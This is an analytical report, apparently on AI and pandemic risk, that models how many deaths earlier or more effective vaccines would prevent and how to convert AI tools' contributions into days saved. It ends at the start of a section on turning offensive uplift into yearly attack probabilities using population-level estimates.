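This is a generous reading of the 100 Days Mission. The mission aims to have a vaccine ready to authorise and manufacture by day 100, but in the rerun vaccinations start that day, and manufacturing and delivery also run 232 days ahead of the real timetable. The 8.33 million figure therefore estimates the deaths prevented by protecting people 232 days sooner, regardless of which stages are shortened. Finishing the vaccine's design 232 days earlier, with 2020's manufacturing capacity, would have saved fewer people.

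### Which countries gain most

| Income group | Deaths prevented | Per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1.33 million | 1.10 |
| Upper-middle | 1.94 million | 1.70 |
| Lower-middle | 4.80 million | 1.44 |
| Low | 0.26 million | 0.41 |
| All | 8.33 million | 1.32 |

Lower-middle-income countries account for more than half of the total, partly because 3.4 billion people live in them and partly because many of them had vaccinated few people when delta arrived. A 232-day head start would have protected many more people before that wave.

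High-income countries gain less from an earlier start because their actual campaigns had already prevented over 8 million deaths. Many reached high coverage before they lifted restrictions. Low-income countries gain least per person because their populations are young and COVID-19 rarely kills young people.

The ranking changes if the benefits are measured in dollars. Barnsley and colleagues also multiply the lives saved in each country by its "value of a statistical life", which is much higher in rich countries. High-income countries then account for 57% of the benefit but 16% of the lives saved. A net risk estimate in expected deaths counts every life equally, so most of the benefit of faster vaccines goes to people outside the rich countries where companies develop most vaccines and AI systems.

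### What happens when restrictions end sooner

The United Kingdom, Israel and Singapore relied on vaccination to lift restrictions in 2021. Governments with a vaccine in April 2020 would probably have done the same, and Barnsley and colleagues tested two ways of doing so.

Under the Target scenario, high-income countries start reopening once they have vaccinated 80% of adults, and other countries once they have vaccinated 80% of people over 60. They lift all restrictions over two months. Under the Economic scenario, every country starts reopening once it has vaccinated 80% of people over 60. It opens schools first, then lifts the remaining restrictions over the following six months. In both scenarios, Rt climbs towards the country's highest levels after April 2020, and reopening pauses while infections are rising.

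| Deaths prevented by the end of 2021 | Restrictions unchanged | Economic | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination 232 days earlier | 8.33 million | 7.12 million | 5.76 million |
| The same, with more manufacturing and stronger health systems | 11.01 million | 10.30 million | 9.20 million |

With the earlier vaccine alone, reopening under the Target scenario reduces the number of lives saved by 2.57 million, or 31%, and reopening under the Economic scenario reduces it by 1.21 million, or 15%. The Target scenario gives each country an average of 70 fewer days of restrictions. The Economic scenario has only about eight more days of restrictions per country than the Target scenario and saves 1.36 million more people. This comparison somewhat favors the slower reopening in the Economic scenario, because the study counts a day as free of restrictions only when Rt is close to its maximum, without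 accounting for how strict the measures were on other days.

The reopening policy affects the estimate more than the uncertainty that the study reports. The 95% credible interval around 8.33 million runs from 7.70 to 8.68 million, so it is about one million wide. It reflects uncertainty about the model's parameters but not about what governments would have done.

For a net risk estimate, 5.76 to 7.12 million deaths prevented is a better starting range than 8.33 million, because it allows for governments reacting to the vaccine. The true number could be below 5.76 million, since both scenarios assume governments wait for high coverage before easing restrictions, and Barnsley and colleagues point out that people might have followed the rules less once they felt safer. They also note that governments might have imposed stricter rules if they had known a vaccine was close, which would have saved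 more lives.

With more manufacturing, all countries start vaccinating on 20 April 2020 and never run short of doses. Stronger health systems bring every country to 40% coverage within a year. With both improvements, reopening in the Target scenario reduces the number of lives saved by 1.81 million instead of 2.57 million. Barnsley and colleagues call the 11.01 million figure unlikely because countries with so much vaccine would reopen early. Their study models the extra capacity only in combination with the earlier start, so we can't tell how many lives the capacity would have saved if the vaccine had still arrived in December 2020.

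### Why one more day is not worth 36,000 lives

Dividing 8.33 million by 232 gives about 36,000 lives saved for each day sooner that vaccination starts. That is more than the roughly 20,000 people who died on an average day in 2020 and 2021. The figure can be higher because starting a day earlier moves the entire campaign forward by a day, which helps people in waves many months later.

It would be easy to take this number and multiply. An AI tool that cut thirty days from the response would then save 1.1 million lives in the next pandemic. But 36,000 is an average over 232 very different days, and the value of speed is S-shaped. COVID-19 also came in several waves, so its curve has several steep stretches with flatter ones between them. (The average also depends on the restrictions, and falls to 25,000 under the Target scenario.)

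The number of deaths prevented by each day of earlier vaccination can differ greatly between rich countries. *Vaccines at Velocity* (Więcek, Johnston and colleagues, 2023) models vaccination starting 30, 60 or 90 days earlier than it did in the United Kingdom and the United States. In the model, starting 30 days earlier prevents 10,000 deaths in the United Kingdom and 53,000 in the United States by July 2021. Starting 90 days earlier prevents 48,000 and 130,000 deaths, respectively.

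| | Lives saved per day, first 30 days gained | Lives saved per day, next 60 days gained |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | about 330 | about 630 |
| United States | about 1,770 | about 1,280 |

With a longer head start, the value of an extra day nearly doubles in the United Kingdom and falls by more than a quarter in the United States. UK deaths rose sharply in early 2021, so starting earlier probably let the campaign reach many more people before the worst weeks. In the United States, Więcek and colleagues find that dose supply limits the campaign only when it starts 90 days early. Some of those last days are worth less because regulators would have approved the vaccine before factories had made enough doses.

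The estimate also depends on when the count of deaths stops. Immunity fades, so a person protected by an early dose in one wave may die in the next. Więcek and colleagues call this the rebound effect and say it is a major source of variation in their results. Barnsley and colleagues stop counting at the end of 2021, so an earlier vaccine may have only postponed some of the 8.33 million deaths they count as prevented into 2022. Variants add further uncertainty, because earlier vaccination could have slowed the virus's evolution or caused a variant that evades immunity, like omicron, to emerge sooner.

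To make a net estimate, an analyst therefore has to rerun the model for the specific number of days saved. For thirty days, the analyst would move the start of COVID-19 vaccination from day 332 to day 302 after the genome's release, let governments in the model respond, and compare the deaths. Repeating this from several start dates would show whether deaths are especially sensitive to vaccine timing during those thirty days.

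### A vaccine made before the outbreak

Current methods may not be able to deliver a vaccine in 100 days. Whittaker and colleagues cite a CEPI analysis that found they are unlikely to take less than 250. The stockpiled vaccine they model avoids most of that delay, because manufacturers make it in advance and vaccination can begin seven days after detection. It is less effective than a vaccine made for the specific virus would be, and they assume an efficacy of 75% against severe disease and 35% against infection.

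In a 2024 preprint, Whittaker and colleagues model a hypothetical pandemic with an R0 of 2.5, in which health workers give a stockpiled vaccine to people over 60 while developers spend 250 days on a vaccine specific to the pathogen. Deaths fall from 8.6 to 3.85 per 1,000 people (55%) without NPIs, and from 7.6 to 3.6 (53%) with a short period of strict NPIs followed by mild ones. They estimate an average reduction of 54%.

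Without NPIs, the stockpile prevents about the same number of deaths even if development of the specific vaccine is shortened to 100 days, because the specific vaccine comes too late either way. With NPIs, the shorter timeline reduces the number of deaths the stockpile prevents, because the 100-day vaccine arrives in time to protect many of the same people. The benefits of a stockpile and faster development therefore overlap, so adding them together counts some prevented deaths twice.

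A separate calculation also produced a figure of 54%. Whittaker and colleagues reran the first year of COVID-19 using the Rt curves from Barnsley and colleagues' study. They assumed a stockpile large enough for 60% of older people, with vaccination starting after the world had reported 1,000 deaths. This stockpile would have prevented 54% of that year's deaths, with an uncertainty range of 37% to 68%. A stockpile for 40% of older people would have prevented 40%, and one for 80% would have prevented 65%. Barnsley and colleagues' similar figure of 57% isn't comparable with this 54%, because it covers a longer period and a different vaccine.

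The stockpile might also help stop an outbreak before it becomes a pandemic. Besides ring vaccination, Whittaker and colleagues simulated vaccinating everyone living within a set distance of hospitalised patients. For a virus like SARS-CoV-1, which caused SARS in 2003, this contained outbreaks with an R0 below 2, or below 2.5 if contacts also quarantined. In their model, 95% of infections with such a virus lead to a hospital stay, so health workers find clusters while they are small. For a virus like SARS-CoV-2, only 5% do, and people also spread it before they have symptoms. For such a virus, vaccinating around patients contained outbreaks with an R0 below 2 only where surveillance was highly sensitive. Containment is therefore plausible for a virus like SARS-CoV-1, especially with rapid isolation and quarantine, but unlikely for one like SARS-CoV-2.

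These results probably overstate how many people a new SARS-like virus would kill today, because Whittaker and colleagues assume that nobody has any immunity to it. *Post-pandemic changes in population immunity have reduced the likelihood of emergence* reports that blood from people with different histories of COVID-19 infection and vaccination contained antibodies against several related animal viruses. Its simulations predict that such a virus is now significantly less likely to become established in humans. A stockpile could save fewer lives if fewer are at risk, but Whittaker and colleagues note that existing immunity could also make the stockpiled vaccine work better, by letting it act as a booster.

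### Speed, effectiveness and factory capacity

Developers sometimes have to choose between an earlier vaccine and a more effective one. Pharos Global Health used an SEIR model of influenza to compare four vaccine technologies, with and without measures to speed up manufacturing and deployment. When combined with finance for surge manufacturing, technologies that are quick to deploy, particularly mRNA and recombinant vaccines, prevented substantially more deaths in the model than highly effective vaccines that came later.

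*Modeling the impact of early vaccination in an influenza pandemic* (Williams, Welch and colleagues, 2025) estimates a similar trade-off between a vaccine's speed and its effectiveness. A vaccine with low effectiveness prevents 38% of the deaths that would otherwise occur after vaccination starts if the campaign begins three months after a pandemic is declared. A highly effective vaccine prevents only 21% if the campaign begins at six months. The difference in total deaths prevented is larger than these percentages imply, because fewer deaths remain to be prevented at six months.

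The US president's Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) reached much the same view in a 2019 report on influenza vaccines. It valued having enough doses at the outset of an average influenza pandemic at $730 billion for Americans. Making that vaccine 30% more effective as well would raise the value to $953 billion. The CEA found that higher effectiveness adds value only if the vaccine is available soon enough. It estimated that each week of delay costs an average of $41 billion over the first twelve weeks, and less after that because fewer people remain uninfected.

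All three analyses favour speed, but that partly reflects the epidemics they model. Williams and colleagues take their epidemic curve from seasonal influenza, which is over in a few months. Pharos lists combining vaccines with public health measures as a future use of its model. If these measures slowed the epidemic enough for both vaccines to arrive before the peak, fewer people would die during the wait for the more effective one, and waiting could save more people overall.

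*Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Che and colleagues) cites an estimate that a 70% effective COVID-19 vaccine would have had the same social value as a 95% effective one that arrived two months later. If an AI tool makes a vaccine more effective but no faster, modelers can use this estimate to convert the improvement into an equivalent time saved, although the conversion would differ for another disease.

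Glennerster and colleagues focus mostly on factories, arguing that in most countries, supply limited COVID-19 vaccination more than delivery or public demand did. One remedy is to build capacity "at risk", which means expanding production during trials even though some of the money will go to vaccines that fail. They cite an estimate that this brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by three months and saved $1.6 trillion. Another is to build capacity before a pandemic starts. The plan they describe would add 24 billion doses a year. Together with further capacity built during the pandemic, that would be enough to give 70% of the world two doses in six months. The plan would cost $60 billion at first and $5 billion a year afterwards, and would avert $539 billion in social losses. Counting only the deaths it prevents, it would cost about $4,000 per year of life saved. None of this benefit depends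 on designing vaccines faster, so funders could spend the same money on factories or on AI tools.

Glennerster and colleagues cite work that expects two or three pandemics at least as severe as COVID-19 per century. At that rate, the 5.76 to 8.33 million deaths that earlier vaccination would have prevented in COVID-19 correspond to between 115,000 and 250,000 expected deaths prevented per year. This estimate covers natural pandemics and assumes that vaccinating 232 days earlier would prevent as many deaths in each as it would have in COVID-19. AI's benefit would include only the deaths prevented by the days it saved.

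### Who paid for the estimates

CEPI funded the study that estimates the value of its own 100 Days Mission. Barnsley and colleagues say they chose the extra scenarios freely and that funders had no role in the study's design, analysis or writing. They thank a CEPI team for helpful discussions, and one of them is an unpaid member of CEPI's scientific advisory board. CEPI also supported the Pharos model and the stockpiled-vaccine study, which has two authors who work at CEPI. Glennerster and colleagues report that the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, funded one author. Więcek and colleagues wrote for 1Day Sooner, which advocates for trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines faster.

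All of these funders and organisations want faster vaccines, but that doesn't make the calculations wrong. Barnsley and colleagues put the lower estimate of 5.76 million in their summary. The preference for faster vaccines is easier to see in how people present the results. CEPI's *New study shows all-in-one coronavirus vaccines could save millions of lives* (2025), its press release about the stockpiled vaccine, says that as many as 65% of first-year COVID-19 deaths could have been averted. That figure is based on a stockpile large enough for 80% of older people everywhere. Whittaker and colleagues call a global stockpile unrealistic, and estimate that 50% of those deaths could have been averted if the stockpile's size varied with each country's income.

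A more serious problem is that the three COVID-19 studies are not independent. Barnsley, Whittaker and Więcek and their colleagues all adapted the model that Watson and colleagues used in 2022. If that model overstates how well vaccines prevent deaths, all three studies probably do too, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

### What carries over to an engineered outbreak

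For a deliberate outbreak, an analyst can still take an Rt curve without immunity, move the date of vaccination, let restrictions adjust and compare the deaths. Limits on manufacturing and delivery would also apply, because factories and clinics face the same constraints however an outbreak begins. Access would remain unequal unless governments change how they share doses.

Reopening early would probably cause a loss in other pandemics too, but of a different size. The 15% to 31% loss comes from a disease that killed roughly 1% or fewer of those infected, and that many people came to regard as tolerable. With a much deadlier disease, people might stay at home whatever the government decided, and a faster vaccine would then save fewer lives but end a much more damaging shutdown.

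The 8.33 million figure does not apply to other outbreaks, because it depends on when particular waves hit, especially delta, and on the months many countries had before their worst wave. An engineered outbreak that began in several countries at once would give fewer countries time to prepare.

The number of deaths that faster vaccines prevent also depends on whom the disease kills. Glennerster and colleagues cite an estimate that vaccinating 20% of the population could cut COVID-19 deaths by 80%, because the risk is so concentrated among older people. That takes about six weeks if 3.5% of the population is vaccinated per week, as Whittaker and colleagues assume. If a disease were equally deadly at every age, then leaving aside any effect on transmission, a campaign would have to protect 80% of people directly to achieve the same cut, which would take 23 weeks. The extra 17 weeks are about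 half of the 232 days that the 100 Days Mission would have saved.

Finally, the COVID-19 reruns assume that a vaccine works, because several did. Developers could draw on decades of research into coronaviruses and mRNA, but one model cited by Glennerster and colleagues still gives only a 73% chance that at least one of the six candidates in late-stage trials by August 2020 would succeed. Multiplying by that chance lowers the estimate of deaths prevented from 5.76–8.33 million to 4.2–6.1 million. The chance could be much lower for an engineered pathogen, particularly if attackers chose it to defeat vaccines.

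## Convert defensive uplift into days saved

An outbreak model has only three inputs that can capture how AI helps defenders. A tool can shorten the time to protection, make a countermeasure more effective, or raise the chance that a working countermeasure exists. An analyst has to trace each AI result to one of these inputs and check whether it meets the condition for being counted.

| AI result | Model input | What to check |
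|---|---|---|
| A design step takes fewer days | Time to protection | Whether the next step can start sooner |
| Surveillance notices an outbreak while it is smaller | Time to protection | Whether anyone acts on the warning |
| A vaccine candidate protects better | Efficacy against infection or death | Whether the result holds in people |
| More candidates pass their trials | Chance that a countermeasure works | Whether candidates fail for the same reasons |

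### Only the longest chain counts

Because some steps in making a vaccine overlap, the wait for the first doses is as long as the longest chain of steps that depend on one another:

$$\text{wait for first doses} = \max_{\text{chains}} \; \sum_{\text{steps in the chain}} \text{duration}$$

CEPI's *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022) allows about five weeks to adapt an existing prototype vaccine to the new virus, eight weeks for trials and one for approval. If a factory starts converting its production line as soon as the vaccine is adapted, and the conversion takes 12 weeks, the first doses come in week 17, three weeks after approval.

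| Change | Approval | Factory ready | First doses | Weeks gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Week 14 | Week 17 | Week 17 | – |
| Design 1 week faster | Week 13 | Week 16 | Week 16 | 1 |
| Trials 3 weeks faster | Week 11 | Week 17 | Week 17 | 0 |
| Conversion 5 weeks faster | Week 14 | Week 12 | Week 14 | 3 |
| Faster trials and faster conversion | Week 11 | Week 12 | Week 12 | 5 |

Faster trials alone would save no time, because the approved vaccine would wait for the factory. Faster conversion alone would save three weeks instead of five, because the factory would then wait for approval. Together they would save five weeks, more than the sum of their separate savings. An analyst assessing several AI tools therefore has to put them all into one timetable, because adding up each tool's savings could give a total that is too high or too low.

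### Where the weeks are

A manufacturer that converted a factory in week 5 would be investing before it knew whether the vaccine would be approved. A 2026 preprint on investments in vaccine preparedness assumes that manufacturers wait longer, until seven weeks before approval, when they are confident it will come. The preprint compares vaccines developed 365, 200 and 100 days after scientists sequence the pathogen.

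After conversion begins, reserved capacity (factory space that a government pays to keep available) produces its first doses in 12 weeks. Existing plants that nobody has reserved take 30 weeks, and new plants take 48.

| Weeks after sequencing | 365-day vaccine | 200-day vaccine | 100-day vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories start converting | 45 | 21 | 7 |
| Approval | 52 | 28 | 14 |
| First doses from reserved capacity | 57 | 33 | 19 |
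| First doses from existing unreserved plants | 75 | 51 | 37 |
| First doses from new plants | 93 | 69 | 55 |

(The preprint's supplement gives both 21 and 22 weeks for the start of conversion in the 200-day case. Seven weeks before week 28 is week 21. The results fit that figure too, because vaccination in the 200-day case runs exactly 24 weeks ahead of the 365-day case in every income group.)

Even with reserved manufacturing capacity, a vaccine that meets the 100-day target isn't available in large supply until week 19, or day 133. If no government has reserved capacity, the first doses come in week 37. Reserving capacity therefore brings doses forward by 18 weeks, mostly by removing the months an unprepared plant needs for planning and alterations. An AI tool that took one week off vaccine design would bring doses forward by one week.

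A faster design tool also has little time left to save. The next table breaks the time to approval into stages. The first stage covers designing the vaccine, testing it in the laboratory and in animals, and making the first batch for trials.

| Weeks | 365-day vaccine | 200-day vaccine | 100-day vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design, preclinical tests and first batch | 14 | 5 | 5 |
| Early trials | 19 | 7 | 0 |
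| Late trial | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Approval | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 52 | 28 | 14 |

The 100-day vaccine arrives 38 weeks sooner than the 365-day one, and shorter trials account for 29 of those weeks. Going from 200 days to 100 does not shorten the first stage, which stays at five weeks. Even if AI cut that stage to zero, which would require making the trial batch instantly, the first doses from reserved capacity would still come in week 14. The preprint's stage lengths come from CEPI, so they are not independent evidence that anyone can achieve them.

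CEPI thinks developers would need 250 to 300 days with the best existing practices. The first stage takes five to seven weeks of that, so removing it entirely would still leave more than 200 days.

AI might save more time in the trials. A full immune response traditionally takes 14 to 21 days to observe, and CEPI wants researchers to find blood markers that predict protection sooner. If they used AI to find a marker that was reliable on day 7, each reading of the trial data could come one or two weeks earlier. Late-stage trials of COVID-19 vaccines averaged 16 weeks, and CEPI estimates that better enrolment, partly through predicting where cases will occur, could cut that by one week.

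Most of the time saved in the 100-day plan comes from regulators accepting different evidence. They would approve the vaccine for the people at highest risk once it had produced an immune response, before anyone knew how many infections it prevented. CEPI says developers should take this route only with the right safeguards, particularly for safety. A modeller who uses the 14-week approval date should therefore start vaccination in high-risk groups only, and assume a wider range of efficacy than for a vaccine with complete trials.

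Starting to convert factories earlier could also save more time than designing the candidate faster. In the 365-day case, the candidate exists in week 14, but plants don't begin converting until week 45. If they began in week 14, they would be ready in week 44, and the first doses would come with approval in week 52 instead of week 75. This would save 23 weeks without speeding up the science, but only if someone funds the conversion before knowing whether the candidate will be approved.

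### From first doses to coverage

First doses protect few people, and the preprint also estimates how long each group of countries takes to reach 40% vaccination coverage.

| Weeks from sequencing to 40% coverage | High income | Upper-middle | Lower-middle | Low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 365-day vaccine, present arrangements | 89 | 106 | 141 | 149 |
| 100-day vaccine | 51 | 68 | 103 | 111 |
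| 365-day vaccine, 2 billion more doses a year of reserved capacity | 88 | 103 | 128 | 132 |
| 365-day vaccine, no priority for rich countries in unreserved doses | 102 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 100-day vaccine with extra reserved capacity and no such priority | 60 | 69 | 71 | 70 |

The 100-day vaccine brings coverage forward by 38 weeks in every group, the same number of weeks it saves in development. Saving one week in design would therefore bring coverage forward by one week everywhere. The extra reserved capacity brings it forward by 17 weeks in low-income countries but only one week in high-income countries, which already have reservations for 500 million doses a year and get the unreserved doses first. How much of the 18-week gain in first doses reaches a given population depends on how many doses the reserved factories can make and who receives them.

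Ending the priority for rich countries gains low-income countries 39 weeks, slightly more than the 100-day vaccine does. Ending the priority also delays 40% coverage in high-income countries by 13 weeks. The effect on deaths therefore depends on how far the epidemic has progressed in each country, and a single number of days for the whole world can't represent it.

Problems with delivery can also cancel out time saved at earlier stages. Under present arrangements, high-income countries at one point hold 560 million doses that they can't yet give, while other countries have none. Producing those doses a month earlier would only keep them in storage longer.

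Reserving the extra 2 billion doses costs about $1.1 billion a year and saves about $110 billion in a pandemic, because reserved doses cost about $6 each and unreserved ones about $19, by the preprint's estimates. In a pandemic caused by a SARS-like virus, with a severity expected about once in thirty years, the extra capacity alone avoids 2–2.7% of total losses (including lives, economic output and schooling), while the 100-day vaccine alone avoids 8.1–9.6%.

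A broad vaccine against SARS-like viruses, developed before the outbreak, prevents 8.7–10% of the same losses. Part of this gain is indirect, because the preprint assumes that the broad vaccine and the later virus-specific one use the same production technology, which lets existing plants convert in 12 weeks instead of 30. An AI tool that helped design the broad vaccine could therefore also save 18 weeks in converting plants to make the virus-specific one. The advantage would disappear if the next pandemic came from another virus family.

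How soon a broad vaccine protects anyone depends on how far it has been developed before the outbreak. Whittaker and colleagues assume a finished stockpile and start vaccinating seven days after detection. The preprint assumes that only 100,000 doses are in reserve and that the last trial takes place during the outbreak, so older people get their first doses in week 19. The first doses of a 100-day vaccine leave the reserved factories in the same week. Two analysts could therefore each cite a published model and still enter dates more than four months apart for the same AI-designed vaccine.

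### What still blocks the 100-day goal

The goal is "not yet achievable", according to Rodriguez-Rincon, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Realising the 100 Days Mission*, which CEPI commissioned from the research organisation RAND and Brown University's Pandemic Center. They find that many of the necessary capabilities exist, but that governments have not financed, connected or practised them well enough to use them quickly. They call the main barriers "often operational rather than technical".

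Several of these barriers lie on the longest chain. Trials need a small batch of vaccine made to the standard required for use in people. If no facility is free to make it, using a computer to finish the design a week early only adds a week of waiting for a facility. After the first approval, regulators in other countries may each do their own review, which delays vaccination there. Rodriguez-Rincon and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance that approval by a trusted authority should trigger a shorter review elsewhere.

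Finance was the top priority for both the defence and the health officials at an exercise in Kuala Lumpur in June 2026. They wanted money committed before an emergency for trial batches, trials and factories that start production at risk. In the 365-day timetable above, this kind of money would let factories start converting in week 14.

This evidence is expert judgement, not a measurement of delays. The researchers interviewed 11 people, and participants in the exercise used a limited number of tokens to choose from prepared options. CEPI also has a financial interest in the answer, since it is seeking another $2.5 billion for its next strategy. But the finding fits the timetable, in which funding decisions change the date of the first doses by months and faster design changes it by weeks. The mission's secretariat, IPPS (2026), likewise distinguishes the science, which it says continues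 to advance, from the political and economic foundations of preparedness.

### Noticing the outbreak earlier

CEPI's 100 days and the preprint's timetable don't count days saved by earlier detection, but the time to protection includes detection, and all the later steps have to wait for it.

Developers of surveillance tools may report how small an outbreak their system can find. During exponential growth, an analyst can convert that into time:

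$$\text{days saved} = \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{\text{outbreak size at detection without the tool}}{\text{outbreak size at detection with the tool}}\right)$$

Detecting an outbreak at a quarter of the size at which it would otherwise have been found saves two doubling times. For the hypothetical virus in the outbreak model, with a generation time of 6 days, that is about 5.5 days at R = 2.5, 17 days at R = 1.5 and 42 days at R = 1.2. Because the days saved by the same tool depend on how fast the virus spreads, a developer who quotes a single figure is assuming a particular growth rate.

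The formula gives the days saved in detection, which are an upper limit on the days saved in response. Vaccine designers need the pathogen's genetic sequence, so a warning from wastewater or hospital records helps them only if a laboratory then sequences the pathogen. If detection comes 17 days sooner but officials wait two weeks for more evidence before they act, the response starts three days sooner. If officials would ignore the warning half the time, the analyst should run the model with and without the days saved and average the deaths.

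Rodriguez-Rincon and colleagues found that defence officials gave more weight to ambitious tools, including AI that tracks how pathogens evolve. Health officials were interested but doubted whether the tools were mature, affordable and usable in practice. They put more emphasis on diagnostic tests and laboratory networks. A better algorithm would not fix another problem participants warned about, which is that a country has less reason to report an outbreak quickly if it expects to be last in line for doses.

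Early detection can lengthen a conventional late-stage trial, which has to wait until enough participants catch the disease. This takes longer if health workers have kept cases low. The 100-day plan avoids the problem because its first approval relies on immune responses. If a timetable includes a conventional trial, the modeller should make the trial's length depend on the number of infections.

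### More effective vaccines

A vaccine's efficacy does not convert to a fixed number of days saved. In one example, the invented virus spreads at R = 1.5 through a population of 10 million, with an IFR of 0.5%. On day 172, a vaccine reaches 80% of people at once. It prevents 75% of deaths among those vaccinated but does not reduce transmission.

By that day, 2.5 million people have caught the virus and another 3.3 million will. Raising the vaccine's efficacy from 75% to 85% prevents about 1,300 more deaths. Delivering the original vaccine one day earlier prevents about 330, so the ten-point increase in efficacy saves about as many lives as delivering the original vaccine four days earlier.

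If the vaccine arrives on day 100 instead, the extra efficacy prevents about 2,300 deaths, because almost all the infections are still to come. Vaccinating everyone on day 0 rather than day 100 would prevent fewer than 40 additional deaths, so no time saving could match the gain in efficacy. An analyst should therefore enter efficacy directly and convert it into days only to explain a result.

The three kinds of uplift can also come from a single product. Whittaker and colleagues find that a broad vaccine slows an epidemic even where it fails to contain it, which gives developers more time to make the specific vaccine. A modeller would enter this slowdown as a lower reproduction number until the specific vaccine is ready. Counting it again as days saved would overstate the benefit.

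### Better odds of success

If q is the chance that a vaccine succeeds, then

$$\text{expected deaths} = q \times D_{\text{vaccine}} + (1-q) \times D_{\text{none}}$$

where the two D terms are deaths with a working vaccine and with none. An AI tool that raises q by ten percentage points prevents a tenth of the deaths that a working vaccine would prevent. For the vaccine that arrives on day 172 with 75% efficacy, that is about 1,000 deaths, or three days' worth. At R = 2.5, with the epidemic already over, it would be close to zero.

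Past vaccine candidates give a baseline for q. The preprint uses data on 96 COVID-19 vaccine candidates, of which 27 reached licensing and a third failed before trials in people. Better design tools might have improved or removed some of the candidates that failed early, but the other failures came later, in trials that depended on how human immune systems responded.

Computational design can already produce promising vaccine candidates. *Efficacy and potential human and economic impact* reports that a computer-designed vaccine protected mice from lethal infection. The vaccine is meant to work against many betacoronaviruses, the group that includes the virus behind COVID-19. This result is about breadth and efficacy in animals. The number of days the vaccine saves depends on whether it works in people and whether anyone finishes developing it before an outbreak. At the preprint's average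 success rates for broad vaccines, a candidate that has completed animal tests has about a one in five chance of passing all three phases of human trials.

The success rates of single candidates also have to be combined into the chance that at least one succeeds. On the same averages, a broad vaccine has a 45% chance of passing its preclinical tests and about a 9% chance of passing every stage. If 14 candidates start, the number needed according to the preprint, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one passes every stage is 72%. If AI raised the preclinical pass rate from 45% to 60% without lowering the quality of what passes, that chance would rise to 83%.

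Assuming that candidates fail independently is optimistic. If developers all use the same design software, their candidates may share a flaw, and then 14 attempts give less protection against failure than calculated. A tool could also raise the preclinical pass rate by producing candidates that do well in mice but fail in later trials. The gain in q would then be smaller or zero.

### Work done before the outbreak

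The 100-day timetable depends on a library of prototype vaccines that developers have tested against related viruses. In 2022, CEPI counted fewer than 30 virus families known to cause human disease, while Rodriguez-Rincon and colleagues report 40 that infect people. An AI tool that helps researchers fill this library speeds up the response by raising the chance that a suitable prototype exists when an outbreak begins.

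Converting such a change into an average number of days can give a misleading estimate of the deaths prevented. Suppose that protection comes on day 100 if a prototype exists and on day 300 if it doesn't, and that AI raises the chance of having one from 40% to 60%. The average date moves 40 days earlier, from day 220 to day 180. Assume again that protection stops all transmission on the day it arrives. For the invented virus at R = 1.5, the outbreak model then gives 27,400 deaths for day 220 and 17,200 for day 180, so the tool appears to prevent 10,200 deaths.

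But the vaccine in this example arrives on either day 100 or day 300, not on the average dates of day 180 or 220. Running the model for both days and weighting the deaths by the two probabilities gives 17,500 expected deaths before the change and 11,700 after it. The tool therefore prevents 5,800 deaths, and using the average dates overstated its benefit by about three quarters. The analyst has to average deaths rather than dates because the curve of deaths against time is S-shaped.

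AI could also bring forward the year in which a 100-day response first becomes possible. The preprint assumes that reaching 200 days takes five years of preparatory work and reaching 100 days takes fifteen, at $700 million a year, so the full programme costs $10.5 billion before discounting. The annual figure is taken from CEPI's budget and the five and fifteen years are modelling choices, so they aren't evidence that this much work would be enough. A fifteen-year programme that began in 2026 would end in 2041.

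Suppose AI tools cut the fifteen years to ten. They would help only with outbreaks in the five years between the two completion dates. They would make no difference to a pandemic in 2030 or 2045, because the 100-day system would be unfinished in 2030 and ready by 2045 with or without them. Glennerster and colleagues cite a rate of two or three severe pandemics per century, which implies a roughly 10% to 15% chance of one in those five years. An annual estimate should credit AI with the faster response only in that period. This timing also matters if attackers gain from AI sooner than defenders do.

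### Measured days and claimed days

The figures for vaccine speed differ in how much evidence supports them. Developers took 326 days from the publication of the COVID-19 genome to the first authorisation that CEPI counts, and the first stage took them 9 to 14 weeks. CEPI's 250 to 300 days is an estimate that combines the best performance at each stage and assumes prior experience with a related virus and enough trial material. The 100-day figure is a goal. An analyst who measures an AI tool's benefit against the 326 days will credit the tool with days that existing practices could save without it.

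Claims about AI also need to be converted into days saved. CEPI supports a consortium, led by the Houston Methodist Research Institute and the University of Leipzig's Institute of Drug Discovery, that uses AI to speed up vaccine development for "Disease X", the placeholder name for an unknown future threat. The stated aim of the AI work is to "vastly shorten" the time needed to design vaccines. A modeller can't turn "vastly" into a number of weeks, and an aim isn't evidence of time already saved.

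To measure the days saved, evaluators would compare how long similar teams take to complete the same stage with and without the AI system, including time spent checking its output. They would also record when the next stage began. If a team designed a vaccine ten days sooner with AI but got its trial batch on the same date as it would have without AI, people would not be protected any sooner. For detection, evaluators would record when officials acted and the false alarms the system raised before then.

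Until an analyst has such a figure for the AI system, the main estimate should assume it saves zero days, and a separate scenario should use the developer's claim. The timetable limits how large that scenario can be, because a tool that speeds up only the first stage can save at most five weeks in the 100-day case and 14 weeks in the 365-day case. No trial of the tool is therefore needed to reject a claim that AI design alone would bring a 100-day vaccine forward by two months.

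## Convert offensive uplift into attack frequency and severity

To turn the success rates from uplift studies into outbreaks per year, an analyst has to estimate how many people could attempt an attack, how many of them would want to, and how often an attempt would cause an epidemic.

Righetti does this for one type of attacker, an individual or a group of up to five people acting without direction from a terrorist organisation or a state. He counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. His model leaves out states and larger groups, so he suggests treating the results as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI.

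### From a success rate to a yearly probability

The model multiplies six inputs:

$$\text{expected deaths per year} = A \times L \times O \times R \times E \times D$$

A is the number of people with the education and money to try. L is the share of them who could do the laboratory work, and O is the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles and evade the authorities. R is the chance that such a person tries in a given year, not the reproduction number. E is the chance that a release grows into an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does.

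Righetti estimates the first four inputs separately for three groups.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford to try (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could do the laboratory work (L) | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Would also overcome other obstacles (O) | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year (R) | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
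| Attacks per year (the product) | 0.60% | 0.16% | 0.05% |

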